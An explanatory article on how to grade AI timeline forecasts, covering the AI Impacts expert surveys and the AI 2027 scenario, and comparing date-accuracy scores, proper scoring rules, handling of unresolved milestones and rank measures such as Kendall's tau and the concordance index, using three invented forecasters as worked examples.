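# Scoring AI timeline forecasts: the order of events and the accuracy of dates

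## What an AI timeline forecast states and how it can be wrong

An AI timeline forecast is a set of predictions about when AI systems will be able to do particular things, such as win at poker, write a good school essay or do a surgeon's job. Governments, companies and researchers use such forecasts to decide what to prepare for and how soon. Most forecasts give dates for several achievements, and therefore also predict the order in which they will come. A forecast can have the right order but the wrong dates, or the reverse.

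*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, describes AI taking over all coding at a leading company and then advancing to superintelligence, all within 2027. Early in 2026 the group checked the scenario's predictions for 2025. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) reports that measurable quantities had moved at roughly 65% of the predicted speed, while most of the developments described in words had happened on schedule. The group interpreted this as the same sequence of events happening more slowly, so that a step due in 12 months takes about 18. In November 2026, however, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) put one quantity, the amount by which AI speeds up AI progress, five months ahead of the scenario. *AI 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality*, a tally of 53 predictions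 from the scenario, also shows events out of order, with some risks arriving before the capabilities that should have produced them.

Three terms help describe errors in forecasts. A *milestone* is a stated AI achievement whose arrival someone can date. The *median date* is the date by which the forecaster gives the milestone a 50% chance of having happened. The *waiting time* is the number of years from the day of the forecast to the milestone, predicted or actual. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported a median waiting time of 9.6 years for AI to write a high-school history essay that would earn high grades and pass plagiarism detectors. The survey of researchers ran in May and June 2016, so the median date fell around the start of 2026. Waiting times are often easier to work with than calendar dates because they can be compared as ratios,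 such as one wait being twice as long as another.

A forecaster who states a median date gives a 50% chance that the milestone will come later, so a single miss is weak evidence that the forecast was bad. A long run of misses in the same direction is stronger evidence, but less so when the milestones are in one field, because these tend to come early or late together.

### The forms a date can take

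A forecaster can fix the probabilities and supply the years. When AI Impacts, the research project that ran the 2016 survey, asked about the school essay this way, the median answers were 2 years for a 10% chance, 7 years for 50% and 15 years for 90%. Or the forecaster can fix the years and supply the probabilities. The median answers to that version, in AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), were a 25% chance within 10 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. In principle these are two ways of reading points off one curve, the rising probability that the milestone has happened by each date. (The two sets of answers plainly do not lie on one curve. More on that below.)

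A dated scenario like *AI 2027* gives a complete order of events but usually no probabilities, so a reader has to find out separately whether its dates are modes, medians or something else. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) states that the dates in *AI 2027* were modes, meaning the single most likely dates, and that the forecasters' modes were earlier than their medians. This is usual for waiting times, because there is a limit to how early a milestone can arrive but not to how late. A reader who grades a modal date as if it were a median will therefore think the forecaster expected the milestone sooner than they did.

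The last common form of forecast sets a date and predicts the benchmark score on that date. In August 2025 Todd estimated that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. The score reached 94% by September 2026, so his estimate was at least 62 percentage points too low. That gap does not directly measure the error in time, which depends on when AI passed 32%. AI had already reached 40% by the end of 2025, so a level that Todd expected after about 16 months came within about four. Other forecasters were far more accurate on the same benchmark over a shorter period. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives a median forecast of 40% for 2025 and an actual score of 40.7%.

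Expert panels now mix these forms. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) describes a spring 2026 round in which panelists gave the dates by which they saw a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of artificial general intelligence arriving. They also forecast the year by which AI will complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success, and the longest task it will complete at that success rate by the end of 2026.

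### The surveys of 2016 and 2022

Few long-range forecasts from panels that started in 2025 can be checked yet, but the AI Impacts surveys go back further. For the first survey, the organisers contacted 1,634 researchers who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 (21%) responded. *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) describes the second, for which the organisers contacted about 4,271 researchers who had published at the same conferences in 2021. They received 738 responses (17%), some of them partial. Almost all the questions were identical, which makes the two rounds unusually easy to compare. AI Impacts ran later rounds in 2023, with 2,778 respondents, and in December 2024, with 1,580.

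The AI researchers surveyed know the technology but are not professional forecasters, as Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) acknowledge about their own respondents in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) also raises the concern that such surveys over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field. In 2016 the organisers compared respondents with a sample of non-respondents and found only small differences in seniority, citations, gender and country of origin, but that comparison cannot rule out a difference in optimism.

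The most important milestones for grading are 32 narrow tasks that appeared in both rounds with minor edits to their descriptions. They range from beating the best human players at new levels of Angry Birds to proving theorems fit for top mathematics journals. Some require a physical robot, such as folding laundry as fast as a shop employee or outrunning the fastest humans over 5 kilometres of city streets. The 2016 respondents expected 20 of the 32 tasks to be achieved within ten years.

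The organisers asked when each task would be *feasible*, meaning that a lab with top-tier resources would need under a year to get an AI system to do it. They told respondents to ignore whether any lab would want to. This makes the forecasts harder to grade, because a public demonstration shows only that a task is feasible by that date. The task may have become feasible a year earlier, or much earlier if no lab cared to try. Some tasks, such as building the running robot, may never be demonstrated even if they become feasible. For tasks expected within three or four years, an uncertainty of one year in the true date is large.

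No respondent put all 32 tasks in order. Each saw four tasks, picked at random, and in 2016 between 24 and 52 people answered for each task. Each respondent gave three points, either three years or three probabilities. The organisers fitted a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's points. This is a standard choice for waiting times because it allows no negative waits and has a long tail of late dates. They then averaged the curves and took the year at which the average reached 50%. "The experts' order" therefore ranks tasks by group averages, and the group is partly different for each task.

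The table shows seven of the tasks from 2016, with the median answer to each form of the question and the combined figure that Grace and colleagues published.

| Task | Years until a 50% chance | Chance within 10, 20 and 50 years | Combined median wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 3 | 70%, 90%, 99% | 3.6 years |
| Beat the best StarCraft 2 players | 5 | 70%, 90%, 99% | 6 years |
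| Write Python code for simple algorithms | 10 | 50%, 79%, 90% | 8.2 years |
| Write a high-school history essay | 7 | 25%, 50%, 90% | 9.6 years |
| Write a *New York Times* best-seller | 30 | 1%, 25%, 62.5% | 33 years |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 35 | 5%, 20%, 50% | 33.8 years |
| Prove publishable theorems | 50 | 5%, 20%, 40% | 43.4 years |

In the essay row, people asked for years put the even chance at 7 years, while people asked for probabilities put it at 20. Asking for probabilities tends to produce later dates, a pattern that appeared in all of the organisers' prediction questions. The organisers assigned the two forms at random, so differences between the groups who answered them are unlikely to explain the pattern.

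Asking for years rather than probabilities also produced earlier dates on the broadest question, about high-level machine intelligence, the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2016 the median respondent who supplied years put a 50% chance 40 years out, while the median respondent who supplied probabilities gave only a 30% chance at 40 years. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) reported that the 50% point was 29 years out for respondents who supplied years and 46 for those who supplied probabilities. In 2023 the figures were 17 and 34 years. Nobody has established which form is more accurate. The organisers give them equal weight, so each published median date is a compromise between two answers that disagree, sometimes by a factor of two or more.

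The choice of form does not stretch every wait by quite the same factor, so it can change the order of events as well as their dates. In the table, people who supplied years put the essay before the Python code (7 years against 10). People who supplied probabilities put the code first, reaching 50% at 10 years against 20 for the essay. Each of those medians comes from perhaps 20 people, so chance could account for the swap, and also for the order of many other close pairs.

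Round-number answers also make the order less clear. Among people who gave years, the median answer was 10 for 15 of the 32 tasks, including transcribing speech, assembling LEGO and composing a Top 40 song. The averaged curves separate those 15 tasks, giving combined waits of 7.8 to 14.8 years, but the smaller gaps are weak evidence of order.

Forecasts from different sets of questions can conflict. The 2016 respondents also gave dates for the full automation of labour, when machines can do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. Occupations are made of tasks, so this should come no later than high-level machine intelligence. But the combined forecast put full automation 122 years away and high-level machine intelligence 45 years away. A similar gap appeared in the 2023 round. Grace and colleagues, writing about that round, say they do not know the cause and note that the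 relationship between tasks and occupations is debatable. It is therefore safer to compare the order of milestones only within one set of questions, and the 32 tasks are the largest such set.

The published paper and the questionnaire for the 2016 survey give different fixed years, which could mislead anyone who rescores the data. The paper gives 10, 25 and 50. The questionnaire, reproduced in AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*, gives 10, 20 and 50, or 10, 20 and 40 for high-level machine intelligence.

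### Three kinds of error

Suppose five milestones arrive 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 years after a forecast. The simplest errors move all the dates but keep their order. A forecaster might add three years to each date and predict 5, 7, 9, 11 and 13. Or the forecaster might misjudge the speed of progress and double every wait, which gives 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20. This second error is a *pace error*, and it grows from 2 years for the first milestone to 10 years for the last.

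A forecaster can also date the middle milestone correctly but get the gaps between milestones wrong. Predictions of 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 are too close together, so the first milestone comes earlier than predicted and the last one later. Predictions of 1, 3.5, 6, 8.5 and 11 are too far apart, so the errors are reversed. The predicted order is still correct in both cases. A forecast that gives every milestone the same date has no order to check.

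The remaining error is a wrong order, where the forecaster expects one milestone before another and they arrive the other way round. Errors of only a few weeks in each date can reverse two milestones that arrive a month apart, but if they arrive thirty years apart, the forecaster has to be badly wrong about at least one of them.

Real forecasts usually combine these kinds of error. To keep the errors mostly separate, this section uses three invented forecasters, Ann, Ben and Cal. Each gives one median date for each of the same five milestones, in years from the day of the forecast.

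| Milestone | Actual wait | Ann | Ben | Cal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| C | 6 | 12 | 8 | 6 |
| D | 8 | 16 | 6 | 6 |
| E | 10 | 20 | 10 | 6 |

Ann has the events in the right order but predicts every wait to be twice as long as it is. Ben is never more than two years off, but he puts B before A and D before C. Cal gives one date for all the events, which happens to be correct for C, and so predicts no order. Someone who relied on Ann would always have known which event was next but would have been unprepared each time, because it came sooner than she predicted. Someone who relied on Ben would have known roughly how many years each event would take to arrive but would twice have worked on the wrong thing first.

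## Measuring how accurate the dates are

The simplest measure of date accuracy is the mean absolute error. For each milestone, take the gap in years between the predicted wait and the actual wait, ignore whether the prediction was early or late, and average the gaps. With $n$ milestones, predicted waits $p_i$ and actual waits $a_i$:

$$\text{mean absolute error} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |p_i - a_i|$$

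Ann's misses are 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 years, so her mean absolute error is 6 years. Ben is off by 2 years on four milestones and gets the last one exactly right, for a mean of 1.6 years. Cal's misses are 4, 2, 0, 2 and 4 years, for a mean of 2.4 years. Ann put the milestones in the right order but comes last, behind Cal, who gave them all the same date. The measure treats each milestone separately, so Ann gets no credit for putting B after A. Cal does fairly well because his date falls in the middle of the real ones.

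Cal's forecast is a natural baseline because it contains no information about individual milestones. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) describes the *skill score* that weather forecasters use to compare a forecast with a baseline. When a perfect forecast has zero error, the skill score is 1 minus the forecaster's error divided by the baseline's. Ben's skill against Cal is 1 - 1.6/2.4 = 0.33, and Ann's is 1 - 6/2.4 = -1.5. The comparison is a bit unfair to Ann, because Cal knew the middle of the sequence in advance. A baseline for a real forecast should use only what people knew on the day of the forecast.

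Averaging the misses with their signs kept also helps. Ann's average is then 6 years too late, while Ben's and Cal's are zero because their early and late misses cancel.

### Errors in years and errors as ratios

An error of two years matters more when a milestone is two years away than when it is thirty years away. If a forecast gives 4 years and the milestone arrives after 2, people who relied on it had half the time they planned for, whereas if it gives 32 years and the milestone arrives after 30, they had 94% of that time. Haider, Hoehn and colleagues (2018) make the same point about medical prognoses in *Effective Ways to Build and Evaluate Individual Survival Distributions*. They consider a prediction of 120 months good if the patient lives 117 months, but a prediction of 1 month bad if the patient lives 4, though both are off by 3 months.

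The usual remedy is to compare the logarithms of the waits:

$$\text{mean log error} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |\ln p_i - \ln a_i|$$

Predicting double the actual wait and predicting half of it now count as equally large errors. Raising *e* to the power of the result gives the typical factor by which the predictions were off.

| Measure | Ann | Ben | Cal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 6 years | 1.6 years | 2.4 years |
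| Mean log error | 0.69 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| Typical factor | 2.00 | 1.48 | 1.58 |

Ann still ranks last by log error, but her log error is 1.5 times Cal's, while her error in years is 2.5 times his. The two most distant milestones account for 18 of her 30 years of total error, but all five count the same in log error. Cal also loses most of his lead over Ann on milestone A, where his 4-year miss is a factor of three.

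With other forecasters, the choice of scale can change the ranking. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, scored European COVID-19 forecasts on both ordinary and logarithmic scales and found that the models' rankings changed. They recommend using the logarithmic version alongside the ordinary one, which seems right for AI timelines too. Ratios are unreliable for short waits, however. If it is unclear whether a task became feasible after one year or two, a prediction of four years could be wrong by a factor of four or only two.

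A more obvious measure of relative error divides the miss by the actual wait or by the predicted one, but both versions have a flaw that the logarithm avoids. Suppose a forecaster thinks waits of 2, 4 and 8 years are equally likely, so the median is 4. The table shows the average error the forecaster should expect from predicting each wait.

| Stated wait | Miss in years | Miss ÷ actual wait | Miss ÷ predicted wait | Log error |
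|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2.67 | **0.42** | 1.33 | 0.69 |
| 4 years | **2.00** | 0.50 | 0.50 | **0.46** |
| 8 years | 3.33 | 1.33 | **0.42** | 0.69 |

Dividing the error by the actual wait favours forecasters who state early dates, and dividing it by the predicted wait favours those who state late ones. Whether absolute error is measured in years or in logs, forecasters minimise their expected error by stating their median. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) proves this in general, and uses a simulation to show how misleading scores can be when forecasters state a different statistic. One simulated forecaster knew the process that generated a volatile asset price and always stated its true mean. Another always gave the same very low figure, yet had the lower mean absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97, because the median minimises that measure and the first forecaster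 stated means.

### Grading at a deadline

Many graders skip the size of the miss and ask only whether each milestone happened by a fixed date. The usual score for this is the *Brier score*, the mean squared gap between the stated probability $q_i$ that a milestone happens by the deadline and the outcome $o_i$, which is 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (q_i - o_i)^2$$

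Zero is perfect, and a forecaster who says 50% every time gets 0.25.

Ann, Ben and Cal gave dates and no probabilities, so a grader might treat each date as a yes or no on whether the event happens by a deadline. If the deadline is the end of year 6, a predicted wait of 6 years or less becomes 100% and a longer one becomes 0%. By then A, B and C have happened. Ann wrongly says no to B and C. Ben wrongly says no to C and yes to D. Cal says yes to all five and is wrong about D and E. Each gets two of the five wrong, so all three score 0.4.

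Scoring by the deadline removes most of the differences between the forecasters. Ann was six years late on C and Ben two years late, but both count as wrong. The score also doesn't reflect the order of events within each group. Cal gets full marks for A, B and C, and would get the same marks if they had arrived in the reverse order. Moving the deadline also changes the ranking.

| Deadline (end of year) | Ann | Ben | Cal |
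|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| 6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 9 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

At year 6, all three would have scored better by giving every event a 50% chance. This is mostly because the yes-or-no reading counts a median date just after the deadline as a "no", when it means a probability a little under 50%. Deadline grading works much better when forecasters state the probabilities themselves.

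Even then, the Brier score does not show whether the probabilities were too high or too low. In *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions*, Charles Dillon looked at 41 questions on whether some AI development would happen by a given date. The questions came from Metaculus, a forecasting website that combines its users' predictions. The combined predictions had a Brier score of 0.203, almost exactly what would be expected if the probabilities were perfectly calibrated. But the median predictions implied that about 17 or 18 of the developments would happen, and only 11 did. Dillon put the chance of so few at 2.5% if the questions were independent. AI questions are not independent, so this is weak evidence that the forecasters expected too much.

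### What makes a scoring rule proper

The Brier score squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome. Scoring the plain gap instead would give forecasters a reason to misstate their beliefs. Suppose a forecaster believes that a milestone has a 70% chance of happening by the deadline. The table shows the average score they should expect for stating various probabilities. Lower scores are better in every column. The last column is the *logarithmic score*, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome.

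| Stated probability | Plain gap | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 70% | 0.42 | **0.21** | **0.61** |
| 90% | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 100% | **0.30** | 0.30 | infinite |

The forecaster does best under the plain gap by claiming certainty, but under the other two scores by stating their true belief, 70%. A scoring rule is *proper* if no forecaster can expect to do better by stating anything other than their true beliefs, and *strictly proper* if they should expect to do worse by stating anything else. Let $S(P,Q)$ be the average score of someone who states $P$ when the truth follows $Q$. The rule is proper if $S(Q,Q) \le S(P,Q)$ for every $P$ and $Q$.

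This matters even when nobody is trying to game the score. If many milestones each had a true chance of 70%, a grader using the plain gap would rank an overconfident forecaster above one who said 70%. Skill scores have a milder version of the problem. According to Gneiting and Raftery, they are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper, though for Brier scores the gain from misreporting becomes negligible with many independent forecasts.

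### Scoring a whole curve of dates

A forecaster who states the probability for every deadline has given a full curve, $F(x)$, the chance that the milestone happens by year $x$. Two proper scores are in common use for such curves. The logarithmic score uses only the steepness of the curve at the actual date, written $f(a)$, which is the probability per year that the forecaster placed there:

$$\text{logarithmic score} = -\ln f(a)$$

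The other is the *continuous ranked probability score*, or CRPS. It is the Brier score added up over every possible deadline, as Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, point out:

$$\text{CRPS} = \int_0^\infty \left(F(x) - \mathbf{1}\{a \le x\}\right)^2 dx$$

The term $\mathbf{1}\{a \le x\}$ is 1 if the milestone has happened by year $x$ and 0 otherwise. The result is in years, and for a forecaster who names a single date with certainty, it equals the absolute error. Repeating the deadline grading above at every possible deadline and adding up the results gives the same 6, 1.6 and 2.4.

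The logarithmic score and the CRPS can rank the same forecasts in opposite orders. Milestone C arrived after 6 years. Suppose Ann had spread her probability for it evenly from year 4 to year 20, which keeps her median at 12, and Ben had spread his evenly from year 7 to year 9, which keeps his at 8. Ann placed 1/16 of her probability in each year, so her logarithmic score is 2.77. Ben placed none on year 6, so his is infinite. But Ben does much better on the CRPS, with 1.7 years against Ann's 3.6, because most of his probability was close to the right date.

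Both scores are proper, so propriety cannot settle which forecaster was better. Waghmare and Ziegel note that proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, and that the choice of rule has to depend on how it will be used. Metaculus chose the logarithmic score partly because it is more sensitive to probabilities near 0% and 100%, which matter for rare but consequential events. The site also adds a small constant to every curve so that nobody gets an extreme score for a case like Ben's. The CRPS seems the better default for grading timelines, because being one year out is plainly better than being ten years out. A grader using the CRPS must again choose between years and ratios, whereas differences between forecasters' logarithmic scores are the same on both scales, as Bosse and colleagues explain.

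### Milestones that have not happened yet

All of this assumes that the grader knows when each milestone arrived. In practice, some milestones won't have arrived by the grading date, so the grader knows only the minimum time they will take. This is a large part of the difficulty of scoring AI timelines. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) reports that a panel of experts considered checking partly unresolved forecasts one of the most important topics for research on AI forecasting.

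Grading only the events that have happened can leave out a forecaster's largest errors. At the end of year 7, only A, B and C are graded, and Ann's mean absolute error falls from 6 years to 4 because her two worst misses are on later events. Ben and Cal tie at 2 years.

A second problem is that the milestones that have happened are disproportionately those that came early. If a forecaster gives each of a hundred milestones a median wait of 10 years, and the forecaster's probabilities are perfect, then after five years every milestone that has happened will have come before its median date. Someone who graded only those would conclude that the forecaster had badly underestimated the pace of AI.

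Dillon ran into this with 41 Metaculus questions that asked for the date of an AI development. Seven had resolved, six of them earlier than the median prediction, which looks like strong evidence that AI was moving faster than forecasters expected. Dillon then checked all 41 questions on a single day. Seven of them had a predicted chance of at least 50% of having resolved by then, which implies that nearly five or more should have done so. Three had. The evidence now pointed weakly the other way, although one of the unresolved questions perhaps should have counted as resolved. (Todd's review of more recent AI forecasts found mostly underestimates, so the direction of this result does not carry over to them.)

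One alternative is to give each unresolved milestone the smallest error it could still have. This is the time since the predicted date, or zero if that date has not passed. At the end of year 7 this gives Ann 2.4 years, Ben 1.4 and Cal 1.6. Ann gains most, because her predictions of 16 and 20 years for D and E count as perfect for now. Haider and colleagues warn that this method favours forecasters who overestimate waits. They also describe filling in the missing dates with estimates from similar patients, but there is no comparable population of past AI milestones.

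*Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues, 2026) develops a cleaner solution for forecasts given as probabilities. The grader cuts the forecast off at the grading day, $c$, where the known outcomes also end. The forecaster's probabilities for all later dates are combined into one, the probability $1 - F(c)$ that the milestone has not happened by $c$. For an unresolved milestone, the logarithmic score becomes $-\ln(1 - F(c))$. Someone who gave the milestone a 30% chance of happening by now gets 0.36, and someone who gave it 90% gets 2.30. The CRPS includes only deadlines up to $c$.

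The score has to stop at the grading day for resolved milestones as well. Avati, Duan and colleagues (2018) proposed an earlier version in *Countdown Regression* that stops there for unresolved milestones but continues past it for resolved ones. They described the score as proper, but Jonkers and colleagues cite later work showing that it need not be. If the grading day is fixed, for example, probability placed after it adds to the forecaster's penalty if the milestone happens by then and adds nothing if it does not. A forecaster could therefore improve their expected score by pretending that any milestone still unresolved on the grading day will happen immediately afterwards.

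The grading day must also not depend on the results. A grader who picks a day because several milestones have just arrived brings back the bias towards early arrivals. Yes-or-no questions can create the same bias. For example, a question about whether something will happen before 2030 can resolve as yes in 2027 but usually can't resolve as no until 2030, so the questions resolved so far will include too many yeses. Checking every milestone at one deadline that has already passed avoids this and is usually the easiest method for an outsider to apply.

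None of these methods can test the part of a forecast that lies beyond the grading day. Two forecasters who gave the same probabilities up to that day get the same score, even if one expects the remaining milestones next year and the other in fifty years.

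## Measuring how accurate the order is

A forecast with dates for five milestones contains ten predictions about order, one for each pair, such as A before B. In general, $n$ milestones make $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. A pair is *concordant* if the two milestones arrived in the order predicted and *discordant* if they arrived in the reverse order. All ten of Ann's pairs are concordant. Ben has eight concordant pairs and two discordant ones, because he put B before A and D before C. Cal gave every milestone the same date, so all his pairs are ties, which are neither concordant nor discordant.

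### Kendall's tau and Spearman's rho

The most direct way to summarise the pairs is the one that Kendall (1938) proposed in *A new measure of rank correlation*. Subtract the number of discordant pairs, $n_d$, from the number of concordant pairs, $n_c$, and divide by the total number of pairs:

$$\tau = \frac{n_c - n_d}{n(n-1)/2}$$

The result, Kendall's tau, is 1 for a perfect order and -1 for a complete reversal, and random orders average 0. Ann scores 1 and Ben scores (8 - 2)/10 = 0.6. When there are no ties, the share of correct pairs is $(1+\tau)/2$, so Ben's score means that 80% of his pairs are correct, not 60%.

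Spearman's rho, which goes back to Spearman (1904), in *The Proof and Measurement of Association between two things*, uses each milestone's place in the sequence. Number the milestones from first to last by predicted date, do the same by actual date, and let $r_i$ be the difference between the two places for milestone $i$. Without ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Ben puts A second, B first, C fourth, D third and E fifth. Four milestones are each off by one place, so the squared differences add up to 4, and his rho is 1 - 24/120 = 0.8. Ann's differences are all zero, so she scores 1 again.

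Cal has no ranking to score, because he put every event in the same place. Rho is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to places in the sequence, so for Cal its formula becomes zero divided by zero. The formula for tau above gives him a 0, which makes him look like someone who guessed at random, although he made no guess about order.

Ben's rho is higher than his tau because a discordant pair lowers the two measures by different amounts. With five milestones, each discordant pair lowers tau by 0.2, whichever two milestones are involved. It lowers rho by 0.1 for every place the two milestones are apart in the actual sequence, so a discordant pair of neighbours lowers rho by 0.1, and a discordant pair made up of the first and last milestones lowers it by 0.4. (The general formula for rho can be rearranged into this form.) The table shows some other ways to get the order wrong.

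| Predicted order | Discordant pairs | Tau | Rho |
|---|---|---|---|
| B A D C E (Ben) | 2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| C A B D E | 2 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| C B A E D | 4 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| E A B C D | 4 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| D B C A E | 5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

The third and fourth orders have the same tau, but the fourth has a much lower rho because it puts the last milestone first. The fourth order is better than the fifth by tau but worse by rho. Tau seems the better default for AI milestones because it is easier to explain, as a share of correct pairs. StatsRef's *Rank correlation* also notes that tau has a simpler sampling distribution. Rho is a useful addition when the main worry is a milestone placed at the wrong end of the sequence.

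### Changing the dates without changing the order

Both measures use the dates only to put the milestones in order. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Kendall tau metric* states that tau stays the same under any strictly increasing transformation, which here means any change that keeps the dates in the same order. The same is true of rho. Here are some changes to Ann's dates.

| Change | Predicted waits in years | Tau and rho | Mean absolute error |
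|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4, 8, 12, 16, 20 | 1 | 6 years |
| Halve every wait | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 1 | 0 years |
| Add a century | 104, 108, 112, 116, 120 | 1 | 106 years |
| Square every wait | 16, 64, 144, 256, 400 | 1 | 170 years |
| Put all five a day apart, around year 6 | about 6 each | 1 | about 2.4 years |

Adding a century to every date doesn't change Ann's tau. She could leave out the dates and submit only an ordered list of names. The last row is nearly Cal's forecast, which doesn't rank the events. If he had moved his dates a day apart in the correct order, his tau would have been 1 and his mean absolute error would barely have changed.

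Grading only the order of events can reduce the error caused by late demonstrations. A task may become feasible well before anyone demonstrates it. If every demonstration lags by the same amount, the recorded dates are all too late, but their order is right. Unequal lags can still reverse the order of milestones that became feasible close together.

Rank measures, however, treat all reversals of neighbours alike. Ben would lose the same amount for reversing A and B whether they arrived a week or thirty years apart. One remedy is to look separately at the pairs about which the forecaster made a strong claim. *Smooth Concordance Metrics for Survival Models* (2026) develops this idea for medical models, with a measure of how well a model orders patients at every size of gap between their predicted risks. A crude version for Ben is to sort his pairs by the gap between his predicted dates. He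 placed six pairs at least four years apart and got all of them right. He placed the other four pairs two years apart and got two right, no better than chance. His tau of 0.6 doesn't show that his order was reliable only where he expected a long gap.

### The concordance index

Tau and rho need a complete sequence of arrivals. Medical researchers had the same problem with patients who were still alive when a study ended, and they usually solve it with the *concordance index*, or C-index. Researchers generally trace the index to *Evaluating the yield of medical tests* (Harrell, Califf and colleagues, 1982), which measured how much a test adds to a patient's prognosis. The paper applied its method to the treadmill exercise test for suspected coronary artery disease and found that the test added surprisingly little to basic clinical measurements.

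The index is the share of comparable pairs that the forecaster put in the right order. A pair is comparable if the grader knows which of the two milestones came first. That takes only one arrival: if A has happened and E has not, A came first, whenever E eventually arrives. If neither has happened, nobody can yet say whether the forecaster was right, and the pair is left aside. Pairs to which the forecaster gave the same date count as half right. Writing $n_t$ for the number of these ties, and counting only comparable pairs,

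$$C = \frac{n_c + \tfrac{1}{2}n_t}{n_c + n_d + n_t}$$

A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Pairs that really did happen at the same time are not comparable.

Suppose the grading day is the end of year 6, when A, B and C have happened and D and E have not. The three milestones that have happened form three pairs with one another and six with the other two, so nine of the ten pairs are comparable, all except D and E. C arrived on the grading day itself. Therneau and Atkinson (2024), in *Concordance*, give the usual convention that a case still unresolved on a given day comes after an event on that day, so C counts as coming before D and E.

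Ann has all nine pairs in the right order and scores 1. Ben has seven right, with the A-B and C-D pairs wrong, and scores 7/9, or 0.78. Cal's nine pairs are all ties, so he gets 4.5 out of 9, or 0.5.

The order of a pair is settled once its first milestone arrives, so later gradings add new pairs without revising old ones. Ben's score still changes as new pairs are added.

| Grading day (end of year) | Arrived | Comparable pairs | Ben's discordant pairs | Ben's index |
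|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A | 4 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 5 | A, B | 7 | 1 | 0.86 |
| 6 | A, B, C | 9 | 2 | 0.78 |
| 10 | All five | 10 | 2 | 0.80 |

These differences come entirely from the choice of grading day, since Ben's forecast never changed. The comparable pairs are also not a fair sample of all pairs. *Covariate-adjusted measures of discrimination for survival data* describes this problem for patients: two people at low risk will probably both outlive the study, so their pair never counts. With AI milestones, the missing pairs are those in which neither milestone has happened by the grading day. If 10 of 32 milestones have happened, 265 of the 496 pairs are comparable, and 220 of those test only whether the forecaster put a milestone that has happened ahead of one that has not. A forecaster who can separate near milestones from distant ones, but has no idea what order the distant ones will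 come in, would score well.

Uno's C-index corrects for patients who drop out of a study early by giving extra weight to the later pairs that remain. The correction makes no difference here, because a grader checks all the milestones on the same day. None of them drops out before the others, so the weights are all equal.

Therneau and Atkinson recommend that graders score predictions over a period that matches how people will use them. They argue against trying to estimate the score over an unlimited future, because nobody will ever observe it and predicting events a decade or more away is close to impossible. For AI timelines, following this advice means reporting the index with its grading day, and comparing forecasters only on the same milestones up to the same day.

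### Other ways to count ties

Round-number answers produce many ties. In the 2016 survey, the 15 tasks with a median answer of 10 years make 105 tied pairs, about a fifth of all pairs of tasks.

A forecaster expects A and B in year 3, C in year 6, and D and E in year 9. Eight pairs are concordant, two are tied and none is discordant. Therneau and Atkinson list several rank measures that differ mainly in how they treat ties, and the table shows their values for Ben, Cal and this forecaster once all five milestones have arrived.

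| Measure | Treatment of ties in the forecast | Forecaster with two ties | Ben | Cal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tau-a (the formula above) | Count in the total, earn nothing | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Tau-b | Shrink the total partway | 0.89 | 0.60 | undefined |
| Goodman and Kruskal's gamma | Leave out | 1.00 | 0.60 | undefined |
| Concordance index | Count as half right | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

A weakness of gamma is that a forecaster can get a perfect score by giving the same date to both events in any pair that looks difficult. Giving half marks for each tied pair is fairer, because the forecaster would get the same score on average by tossing a coin, and so neither gains nor loses by admitting ignorance.

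### Criticism from medical statistics

Heavy use of the concordance index in research on predicting patients' survival has led to a backlash. Lillelund, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, cite an earlier finding that more than 80% of studies used it as their main measure. They reviewed 92 papers from 2023 to 2025 and judged that about 72% failed to match their measures to their aims or to deal properly with unresolved cases. One of their examples is MOTOR, a model trained on 55 million patient records to predict when medical events will happen. Its developers tested how well it ranked patients and whether its probabilities were sound, but did not directly test how close its predicted times were to the actual times.

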